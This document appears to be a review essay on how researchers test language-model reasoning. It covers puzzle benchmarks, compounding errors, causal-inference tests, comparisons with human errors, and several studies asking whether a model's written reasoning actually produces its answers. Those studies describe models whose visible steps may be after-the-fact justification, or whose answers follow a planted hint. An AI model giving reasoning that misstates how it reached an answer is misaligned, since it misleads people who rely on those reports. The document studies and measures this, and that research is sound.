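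In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) attributed the models' failures to the tests. With a boat for three people, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs, so the models had received zero on unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long puzzles ran into output limits, and that models sometimes stopped on purpose to avoid writing out thousands of moves. When he asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded.

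The argument about length turned out to be weaker than it first seemed. The first version of Lawsen's comment assumed that models had to repeat the whole list of moves at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where accuracy collapsed. But the models listed their moves only once at large sizes. At about ten tokens per move, 12 disks take around 41,000 tokens and 13 take 82,000, so the limit can't explain a failure at eight. Lawsen corrected the calculation but kept his conclusion, on the grounds that models may stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. (He credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but says that a human reader of the draft suggested the mistaken assumption.)

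The request for a program is also weak evidence. The recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi is in many programming textbooks, so a model can write it from memory. Lawsen acknowledges that he ran too few trials for a reliable result.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the first wrong move usually came early, around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require, so the models had not run out of space. They also responded to the suggestion that random word choice causes the errors by turning off that randomness. DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed, and it did slightly worse than with the randomness on.

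Critics had also wondered whether the algorithm failed to help because models already knew it. The researchers therefore gave models an algorithm for Checker Jumping, a less famous puzzle, and again saw no meaningful improvement. But that algorithm only tells the solver to try possible moves and back up from dead ends. Following it still involves a search, so this experiment doesn't show that models fail to carry out a known sequence of steps.

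### Small slips and sudden collapse

An early first error rules out the length limit as the cause of the failure, but we'd also expect one from occasional slips. Shojaee and colleagues counted a solution as correct only if every move was legal and the last one reached the goal. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, and never recovers from a mistake, it completes t moves correctly with probability pᵗ.

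| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

In the third column, success falls from 73% to 8% with three more disks, although the model's accuracy on each move is the same. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the number of steps a model can complete with probability s, which is about ln(s)/ln(p) if its accuracy on each step is p. For a 50% chance of success, that is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

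To separate execution from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. The models didn't need to plan or to know anything beyond the list. When Qwen3-32B answered without intermediate reasoning, it was almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns it had more than a 50% chance of having made a mistake. The error rate also rose as the task went on, partly because models that saw their own earlier mistakes made more of them. Seeing earlier mistakes didn't have this effect on reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 could carry out more than 100 steps in a single answer, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and GPT-5 over 2,100. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures on long tasks should not be mistaken for an inability to reason.

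The constant error rate in the table is a simplification. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier with 12 disks than with ten, which suggests that its error rate depended on the size of the puzzle. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula. They assume that small errors build up in a model's attention mechanism, which selects the relevant parts of the earlier text, and that the model goes wrong once the total crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length of the task c, a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which an error can go:

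a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function and γ is its incomplete version. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). With the noise rate fixed at r = 0.0001, the model's accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula usually fitted well, but results deviated from it systematically on some tasks, and it failed completely on one. This shows that a collapse in accuracy needn't mean a collapse in reasoning. It doesn't show that slips caused the collapse Apple reported, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit well even if the explanation behind it is wrong.

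### What the re-tests found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each setting. When they used only solvable versions of River Crossing, the model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat for four, but had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three. This fits the distinction between planning and execution, because a solver with a boat for four can repeat one simple routine, while the five-pair puzzle has very few solutions and requires a search. Gemini also had little trouble with a boat for two, the setting in which Claude had failed with three pairs, so not all reasoning models of 2025 shared that failure.

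The Tower of Hanoi results were less favourable. The researchers asked for only a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was long, but Gemini still failed consistently at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the length of the output wasn't the whole problem. That seems right, but their method doesn't rule out slips, because the model still needed 255 correct moves and one mistake ended the attempt. Slips are a less likely explanation for the repeated back-and-forth, since those moves were mostly legal.

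A system that makes slips rare enough can solve much longer puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The system splits the work into small steps, so its success shows that language models can get the individual moves right, but its designers had already decided how to divide the problem. Some researchers now use these puzzles only to study execution. *LEAD* (2026), for example, gives models the optimal strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping and tests whether they can carry it out.

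Shojaee and colleagues also concluded that models have trouble carrying out steps they have been given, so the two sides disagree largely about whether reliable execution is part of reasoning. Someone who needs a correct answer has good reason to count it, because a wrong answer is no more useful when a slip caused it. But the difference between a slip and a lack of understanding matters for deciding whether argument and causal inference are separate abilities, since a person can understand long division and still make an arithmetic mistake.

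Causal tests have the same problem, since a Corr2Cause question with many variables requires a long chain of correct steps. Qwen3.5-27B's low free-text scores on questions with seven and eight variables could come from slips, the length limit, or not understanding the method. Researchers can tell these apart by recording which answers the limit cut off, finding the first wrong step in each of the others, and checking whether the error rate per step rises as the graph grows. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) takes the simpler precaution of stopping the Tower of Hanoi at eight disks, where every puzzle is solvable and fits within the limit.

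### A claimed proof that the failure is fundamental

A proof that language models can't infer causal structure would make the design of the tests matter much less. Amartya Roy and Sonali Parbhoo claim such a proof in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (May 2026). They argue that three common methods can't teach a model to distinguish causal graphs that produce similar data: training on correct answers, training on preferences between answers, and giving examples in the prompt.

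The theorem is about a kernel predictor. Such a system converts each question and candidate answer into a fixed list of numbers, called features, and adds them up with learned weights to get a score. B is the maximum overall size of the weights and κ the maximum size of the features. Two answers are δ-similar if their features point in nearly the same direction, with δ = 0 meaning exactly the same direction. The theorem states that

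score of right answer − score of wrong answer ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

If B and κ are both 1, the scores can differ by at most 0.2 when δ is 0.02, and by at most 0.02 when δ is 0.0002. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as graphs grow, because the description gets longer while the competing answers still differ by only a few words. The weights would have to grow without limit to keep the scores a fixed distance apart.

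The proof wrongly treats feature vectors that point in the same direction as identical, even though they can differ in length. For example, if the right answer has a single feature with value 1 and the wrong answer has 0.5, then δ is zero and the theorem implies equal scores, but with a weight of 1 the scores are 1 and 0.5. The bound does hold if all feature vectors have the same length, so adding that assumption would repair the proof.

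Even the repaired theorem has little to do with causes. It applies whenever a long text comes with two short answers, such as a lease and the question of whether the tenant may keep a dog. If the argument showed that models can't judge causal graphs, it would also show that they can't answer yes-or-no questions about long documents, which they do all the time. When a model picks the answer with the higher score, a small difference in scores is enough for it to be right.

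The theorem also depends on "lazy" training, in which the features stay almost fixed and only their weights change. Roy and Parbhoo acknowledge that networks can leave this regime and learn new features. They suggest that this might avoid the obstruction, but they don't analyse this case.

The theorem doesn't show that a model reasoning in steps must fail. Its definition of an answer includes the written working, but the claim that δ shrinks assumes that the working for the right and wrong answers is the same until the last step. A model that follows the PC algorithm writes down links and colliders long before it reaches a conclusion. If two graphs differ, that working will usually differ early, and the final decision will no longer depend on a few words in a long description.

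Test results also don't support the claim that language models in general can't do causal inference. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma-4-31B both scored about 85 on Corr2Cause when Sun and colleagues gave them instructions and asked for a single answer. Roy and Parbhoo compare their own method only with models that received no such instructions. In their test, GLM-5.1 scored 34.2 without help, even with its reasoning mode on, and 93.2 with their method. Their results add to the evidence that recent models do badly when they aren't given a procedure, but don't show that the models can't follow one.

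### Checking the labels

The chain V1 → V2 → V3 and the fork V1 ← V2 → V3 are Markov equivalent, so in Corr2Cause the correct answer to "V1 causes V2" is no, whichever graph produced the description. Roy and Parbhoo incorrectly write that the two graphs are not Markov equivalent, and use them as an example of identical descriptions that require opposite labels. If identical questions did have opposite labels, even a perfect reasoner would get half of them wrong.

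The same confusion affects the proposed solution. The method asks a language model what would happen if someone changed one variable, then uses the replies to choose among candidate graphs. Since no variable is actually changed, the model has only the original description, which can't settle whether changing V1 would affect V3. The guarantee that the method finds the true graph assumes that the model answers such questions correctly more than half the time, but the model has no information that would let it do this for equivalent graphs. Finding one true graph is also the wrong goal for Corr2Cause, because a claim can be true in that graph and false in others that fit the description equally well.

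Roy and Parbhoo also introduce Extended Corr2Cause, which has 18,000 test questions about graphs with 7 to 24 variables. According to their description, the correct answer to every question is no. A program that always answers no would then score 100%, while their best model scored 83.2%. If every correct answer is no, the test can't distinguish a model that infers causes well from one that tends to reject claims. For F1 on the original benchmark, the equivalent check is a program that always answers yes.

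That description doesn't match a table in the appendix, which lists between 16% and 46% of the examples as positive, depending on the size of the graph. If those figures apply to the test questions, always answering no would score about 63%. If they apply only to the training questions, the fine-tuned models were trained on data in which yes became more common as graphs grew, then tested on questions where the answer was always no. That could explain some of the drop in their scores, from 69.7% on the smallest graphs to 35.1% on the largest, which the paper presents as evidence for the theorem. We can't tell what these scores mean until the labels are clear.

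Anyone can check this before looking at any model by counting the labels, working out what giving the same answer every time would score, and solving a few questions by hand. These steps would also have exposed the impossible River Crossing puzzles.

### Contamination and wording

Most of the faults above make models look worse than they are, but contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers end up in the training data, usually makes them look better. Shojaee and colleagues found a possible case in the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Models did worse on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while people did better. If the 2025 exam was easier, the models may have done well on the 2024 exam because its problems were in their training data. This isn't conclusive, because different people took the two exams and the problems that are hard for models may differ from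 those that are hard for people.

Contamination, where test material appears in a model's training data, can hide a gap between argument and causal inference as well as create one. A model can memorise the answers to a public causal benchmark, which would raise its causal score and make the gap look smaller. The training data may also include many successful arguments about a debate topic, and reusing them could make the gap look larger. A fair comparison therefore needs new causal problems and debate topics that people haven't already argued about at length.

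The wording of a prompt can also change what a test measures. Lawsen points out that the Blocks World prompt asks for the shortest possible solution, but the grading program accepts any valid one. A valid solution is fairly easy to find, but nobody knows an efficient general method for finding the shortest. A model that followed the prompt therefore faced a much harder task than the one it was graded on.

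A subtler example comes from Shojaee and colleagues' evidence that reasoning models "overthink" easy puzzles. They print Claude 3.7 Sonnet's working for a two-disk Tower of Hanoi, in which the model finds the solution immediately and then goes over it six more times. The model treated the description of the goal as containing a typo and kept returning to how to read it, so some of the apparent overthinking may have been a reasonable response to a confusing prompt.

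### Run-to-run variation and AI judges

Most language models choose their words partly at random, so the same test can give different scores each time it is run. Sun and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-27B three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine those choices. Writing out the graph improved its F1 by 12.8 points in the first run, 4.0 in the second and 10.2 in the third. They also tested whether each improvement could be due to chance, using only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong, and found that the second was not statistically significant. If they had done only that run, they might have concluded that writing out the graph made little difference.

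Across the three runs, the model changed its answer at least once on 111 of the 1,162 questions when it reasoned in free text, and on 48 when it wrote out the graph. The correct answer to most of the 111 questions was yes. This has a large effect on F1 because only 180 questions have that answer, so missing nine more of them lowers recall by five percentage points.

The difference between two test scores is less certain than either score alone. If an argument score and a causal score each have a standard error of 3 points, the difference between them has a standard error of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. A 5-point gap could then easily be due to chance, but the 70-point gap in the one-ability example could not. Repeating the tests can rule out chance, but it can't correct for one test being harder than the other.

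AI judges can distort a comparison even if their error rates are the same for every model. In the image experiments of Cai and colleagues, judges given a plain explanation accepted 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones. Suppose a judge with these rates grades two models on causal questions, and the first is right 40% of the time and the second 80%. The judge will accept 0.4 × 87.4 + 0.6 × 70.3 = 77% of the first model's answers and 0.8 × 87.4 + 0.2 × 70.3 = 84% of the second's. The measured difference is 7 points when the real one is 40, and the first model appears to be good at causal inference although it is usually wrong.

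Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates, which they can estimate by having the judge grade answers they have already checked. In this example, the true accuracy is (score − 70.3)/(87.4 − 70.3). But the denominator is only 17.1, so a one-point error in the score changes the corrected accuracy by almost six points. For causal questions with definite answers, it is safer to grade the conclusion against an answer key and use the judge only for the explanation.

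## Comparing models with people and examining their internal processing

Even when a test is sound, a model's failure can be hard to interpret. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave people and language models the same questions about everyday causes and effects, and found that both often solve one problem but fail another with the same structure. Critics often argue that a model which fails in this way never understood the problem it solved, but this argument works only if people who understand a problem don't fail in the same way.

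### The soup on the table

Studdiford and Lupyan, psychologists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wrote 433 short scenarios, each with a blank and two possible ways to fill it. Some describe a cause and ask for its effect, while others describe an effect and ask for part of its cause. In January 2025, the researchers had 142 people each answer 55 questions online. They also tested 46 models on the questions.

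People got 71% right on average. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 87%, while Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B did about as well as people. The smaller Gemma 4 12B got 61%, but its pattern of right and wrong answers was the closest to people's. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.89 across 22 combinations of topic and question type.

A small change to a scenario can cause errors. In one example, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. People and models are very accurate on this version, but both often answer "warmer" when the soup is on the table and should get colder. Yet when people read that the soup got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they can usually work out that it was on the table. The type of food also affects people's accuracy, with 79% correctly answering that coffee on the table would get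 colder but fewer than 1% doing so for stew.

Similar differences appeared across whole groups of scenarios:

| Question about | Easier version | People correct | Harder version | People correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An object's state | The action changes it | 92% | The action doesn't change it | 79% |
| An object's position | The action changes it | 88% | The action doesn't change it | 70% |
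| North, south, east or west | A distant place | 64% | A nearby object | 58% |
| Front, behind, left or right | A distant place | 75% | A nearby object | 67% |

If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali. Studdiford and Lupyan suggest that the word "Chicago" brings to mind a map with fixed directions, while "painting" brings to mind a room, where people rarely think about north and south. If so, "in front of" and "behind" should be easier with a painting than with a city, but people found them harder. In their discussion, the researchers state the opposite, contradicting their own results.

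### Did people really make mistakes?

To check whether the people in this study had been guessing or not paying attention, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people (49 according to the methods section). They later repeated the questions each person had got wrong, then asked the person to justify the answer. People tended to repeat their errors and defended them in writing. Accuracy on the first and second attempts correlated at 0.60, and a wrong first answer raised the odds of a wrong second one by a factor of 3.84. That calculation requires some repeated questions that people had first got right, but the description mentions repeating only wrong ones, so the procedure is unclear.

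Guessing also can't explain the stew result, because people who guess between two options are right about half the time. But people may have had a good reason for their answer. Someone who reads that the stew is on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, since there would otherwise be no reason to mention the stove. Models could have learned the same habit from stories that people wrote. In that case, people and models give the same answer because of how they read stories rather than because they misunderstand stoves.

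The answer key also needs checking. In one example in the appendix, a box is east of Ali, Ali turns around, and the listed correct answer is "West of". Under the rule the researchers apply elsewhere, the box is still to the east. In another, Mark starts north of Milwaukee and goes west, but the only options are northeast and southeast. These may just be typing errors in the table of examples. If they are also in the test itself, some answers recorded as wrong were sensible.

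### What brittleness can prove

Most people also fail the soup question, but few critics would conclude that most people can't reason about causes. Brittleness alone therefore can't prove that a model isn't reasoning. Studdiford and Lupyan go further, concluding that everyday causal reasoning in both people and models relies heavily on pattern matching. They don't consider this a poor substitute for reasoning, because details often matter in everyday situations and an abstract rule may leave out important ones. They also point out that people who can state the rule for even numbers sometimes misjudge 798 as odd.

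This weakens one argument for treating models as uniquely jagged, but other differences between people and models remain. People did about equally well with every shuffled alphabet while GPT-4 got worse, and people beat the leading models of 2025 at learning unfamiliar grid worlds. The everyday scenarios can't explain those results, because they involved familiar things, such as stoves, whose workings nobody had to discover. The study also doesn't show whether people or models justified their wrong answers convincingly, which a comparison with persuasive argument would require.

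The strongest models also avoided many of the errors that people made, so they were more accurate but less like people. Some of their advantage may come from being able to reason at greater length. Models were instructed to respond with only a word or phrase, but DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. It wrote more on the questions that people found harder, even though it usually got them right.

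### Following a stated causal rule

Models don't always share people's tendencies. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 students on questions about a collider, where two independent causes have the same effect. Each question asked for a probability from 0 to 100.

Once we know that a lawn is wet, learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. Psychologists call this consequence of conditioning on a collider explaining away. With C₁ and C₂ for the two causes and E for the effect, its size is

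EA = P(C₁ | E, not C₂) − P(C₁ | E, C₂)

The students averaged about 0.1, and most models averaged much higher. Unlike most models, students also tended to treat the two causes as related when they knew nothing about the effect, although the task described the causes as independent. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) had found a similar pattern, with 24 of 30 models explaining away more strongly than people did.

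It is tempting to conclude that the models reasoned better, but the questions had no correct numerical answers, because they didn't specify how common or how strong the causes were. Dettki and colleagues instead looked for the assumptions that best fitted each set of answers, using the formula

P(E | C₁, C₂) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m₁ and m₂ are the causes' strengths, and b is the chance that something else produces the effect. Most models answered as if the stated causes were nearly sufficient and little else could produce the effect. People allowed more for causes that the question hadn't mentioned.

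That assumption changes how much explaining away is reasonable. Suppose each cause is present half the time and has a strength of 0.8. EA should be 0.45 if nothing else can produce the effect (b = 0), but only 0.12 if b is 0.5, which is close to the students' average. Weak explaining away may therefore be correct for someone who thinks the lawn could be wet for many other reasons.

Irrelevant text in the prompt made many models explain away less and treat the independent causes as related more often. Step-by-step reasoning largely reversed the drop in explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed across the eight versions of the test. Whether models resemble people may therefore depend on what information the task supplies. These questions state the causal rule, whereas the soup question leaves readers to fill in the mechanism from what they know.

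### Removing parts of a model

Similar answers don't prove that two systems produce them in the same way. Researchers can't remove parts of a person's brain to find out, but they can do this with a model whose internal workings are public. Studdiford and Lupyan examined attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier words in a text. (They also call them neurons, which usually refers to smaller units.) Their main experiment used Gemma 4 12B and had four steps:

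1. They wrote six variants of each scenario. Three changed something that affects the right answer, such as "north" to "south", and three changed something irrelevant, such as "painting" to "vase".
2. They had the model process the original scenario, but replaced the output of one head with its output from a variant, and measured how far this moved the model towards the right or wrong answer.
3. They ranked the heads by whether the relevant or the irrelevant changes had more effect. This gave one group sensitive to structure and another sensitive to content.
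4. They set the outputs of the top heads in each group to zero and measured how well the model's answers still matched the pattern of human accuracy. For comparison, they did the same with randomly chosen heads.

Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the model's similarity to people much more than removing random heads did, while removing structure-sensitive heads reduced it less. On average, the correlation with human accuracy was about 0.2 lower without the content-sensitive heads than without either of the other groups. The researchers found smaller differences in the same direction across 15 models. So these models represent the structure of a scenario, but that isn't what makes their answers resemble people's.

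The result follows partly from how the researchers defined content-sensitive heads, which is as the heads through which irrelevant words affect the answer. Irrelevant words also affect people's answers, so removing these heads should make a model less like people, but only if it reacted to those words in a similar way. The content-sensitive heads also tend to come earlier in the model, where removing them can disrupt all later processing, and the researchers didn't match the randomly chosen heads for position.

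Even without these problems, the experiment would show only why models answer as they do and would provide no direct evidence that people's brains use the same mechanism. It also leaves out the models that did best, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers used both through their developers' services, which didn't let them inspect the models' internal processing, so they don't know whether these models rely more on abstract structure. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so someone could test at least that model.

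### Do models contain a model of the world?

Other researchers have looked for internal representations that go beyond associations between words. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) reviews several examples. One is a small network trained on sequences of Othello moves, which developed an internal representation of the board. Researchers could control the network's output by changing that representation. According to the paper, however, the complexity of these tasks makes it hard to tell which patterns in the training data produced the representations.

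*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studies structures that a model learns from its prompt. The model reads a long text in which each item is a neighbour of the previous one on a graph. The researchers saved the model's internal state after it read a text based on one graph, then inserted that state while the model was reading a text based on another. The model then favoured moves that fitted the first graph, including moves that never appeared in the second text. This rules out simple copying from the second text, though the inserted state could still contain a record of moves in the first.

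Both results are evidence that language models can represent structure and use it to predict what comes next. But the links in these graphs show which items can follow each other, not which things cause others. A model could learn these links perfectly and still be unable to predict what would happen if someone intervened.

### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

When a model writes sound steps followed by a right answer, it may have computed the answer first and written the steps to justify it, though readers usually assume that the steps produced the answer. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) argues that observation alone can't distinguish these possibilities, for the same reason that a correlation can't show which of two variables causes the other. To find out, researchers have to change the steps and see whether the answer changes.

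In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) did this on mathematics and logic problems. They divided a model's work into four parts: the instruction, the private thinking of a reasoning model, the visible steps, and the answer. They replaced the thinking or the steps with random ones, or added a misleading hint to the instruction, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in three of their tests.

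| Change | DeepSeek-R1, multiplication | GPT-4, multiplication | GPT-4, addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.0 | 81.6 | 99.8 |
| Random thinking | 98.8 | – | – |
| Random steps | 65.2 | 4.0 | 99.4 |
| Misleading hint | 98.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |

In the ideal pattern, the steps affect the answer and the hint doesn't. Both models fit this pattern on multiplication problems. On addition problems, GPT-4's answers depended on the hint but not on the steps, so the steps look more like a justification than the source of the answer. Random thinking made almost no difference to DeepSeek-R1's answers, but the original thinking may still have shaped the steps, which the researchers kept in place.

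Each model took six tests. Ordinary models fitted the ideal pattern in 30% of tests and reasoning models in 63%. The difference seemed to depend on training. Three distilled models, trained to imitate another model's written reasoning, fitted it in half of their tests, no better than an ordinary model of similar origin. QwQ-32B, trained mainly with rewards for correct answers, and DeepSeek-R1, trained with both methods, each fitted it in five of six.

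Fu and colleagues also trained a small model with rewards for correct answers to mathematics problems. After training, it fit the ideal pattern in four tests, including all three logic tests, up from one before. But its answers didn't depend more on its steps. The average effect of random steps fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7% of the largest possible effect, while the effect of the hint fell from 7.5% to 5.5%. The model mainly got better at ignoring misleading hints.

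The classification also depends on statistical significance, which is easier to reach with more questions. A hint that reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition problems by 1.8% counted as affecting the answer because the test had 500 questions. Random steps that reduced GPT-4's accuracy on a logic test by 7.1% counted as having no effect because that test had only 204. The sizes of the effects are therefore more informative than the percentages of "ideal" cases.

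Later work suggests that other training can make models rely on their written reasoning more than rewarding correct answers does. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) measures how far a model's answer shifts when researchers change a hint in the prompt (P) and when they change it in the written reasoning (R). The score, (R − P)/(R + P), is 1 for a model that relies only on its written reasoning and −1 for one that relies only on the prompt. On arithmetic problems with hints, training designed to make models use their reasoning reduced the prompt's direct influence more than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

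Distillation has also shown drawbacks outside mathematics. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checks the steps that a small model writes on medical questions, before and after it learns from another model's reasoning. The model's answers became more accurate but its steps less reliable. A false step could mislead someone who reads the reasoning for medical information, even if the step had no influence on the answer. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) reports a similar trade-off on questions about scientific documents, where the researchers changed or deleted the evidence to see whether the answers changed.

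### What each intervention can establish

Changing the text shows whether the answer depends on it, but not how the model processes it. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) therefore replaces the model's internal state at the positions where the model reads its reasoning with the state from a run without reasoning, then measures the drop in the original answer's log-probability. If the answer's probability falls from 80% to 20%, for example, the drop is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. It also makes replacements at the same number of random positions elsewhere in the text. If those cause an equally large drop, the effect isn't specific to the reasoning.

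*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that researchers should match claims about the inside of a model to the type of causal evidence they have. The methods used on written reasoning support different claims:

| Method | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare steps with answers | Good steps tend to accompany right answers | Whether the steps produced the answers |
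| Replace the steps | The answer depends on the text | Whether the text describes the model's actual process |
| Delete some steps | The model can answer without them | Whether it used them when they were there |
| Replace the internal state at the steps | The answer depends on information stored there | Whether that information matches the meaning of the words |

None of these methods measures whether a model is good at causal inference. Fu and colleagues use "causal" to describe how the model arrives at its answer, and their problems weren't about causes. In the closest experiment on a causal task, Sun and colleagues replaced the graph in Corr2Cause questions, which usually changed Qwen3.5-27B's answer when the model couldn't also see the premise.

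### Reasoning or retrieval?

Researchers disagree about what these results mean. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), Melanie Mitchell accepts that reasoning models do better than ordinary ones, but says that their written reasoning may not reflect what happens inside them and that much of it can be removed. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that 30% to 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had minimal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Those steps may still be related to the answer, because if a model checks a calculation twice, deleting either check may change nothing.

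Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, describes what the models do as "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the written reasoning makes a good answer more likely, but it needn't describe how the model finds that answer. His laboratory found that replacing correct reasoning with wrong or irrelevant text didn't reduce a model's performance on a formal task. William Merrill and colleagues had earlier shown that even rows of dots could replace written reasoning.

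These findings can be true even though random steps had a large effect in Fu and colleagues' experiment. A model might learn during training to use dots or irrelevant text, much as people can learn an arbitrary code, but it may still fail if someone replaces its usual steps with random ones after training. The answer can therefore depend on the text even if the text poorly describes how the model reached that answer. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to describe their process faithfully.

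Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical view. He told Quanta Magazine that the company's model reasons as a person would, and pointed to its solution of a famous open problem in geometry in May 2026. He attributes the failures in Apple's puzzle study to a quirk in how developers trained earlier models, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have this problem. The geometry result is strong evidence that the model can produce valid new mathematics, which is hard to explain if "retrieval" means repeating stored answers. It is weaker evidence against Kambhampati's view, because he accepts the result and thinks models can combine pieces of what they've learned into something new.

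Outsiders can't settle the matter by examining how the model produced the proof, because OpenAI didn't release the original text of its reasoning. It released a summary that two experts had rewritten with another model's help. Google DeepMind and Anthropic also keep their models' raw reasoning private. Interventions like those of Fu and colleagues require access to this reasoning, so independent evidence comes mostly from open models, which may work differently from the best ones.

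Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, suggests judging a system by whether it applies an algorithm reliably, regardless of whether anyone calls that reasoning. Outsiders can test this even in a closed model by changing the problem and checking whether the model's answers remain correct. Mitchell worries that a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail when the problem changes, and that users may not notice in fields where answers are hard to verify.
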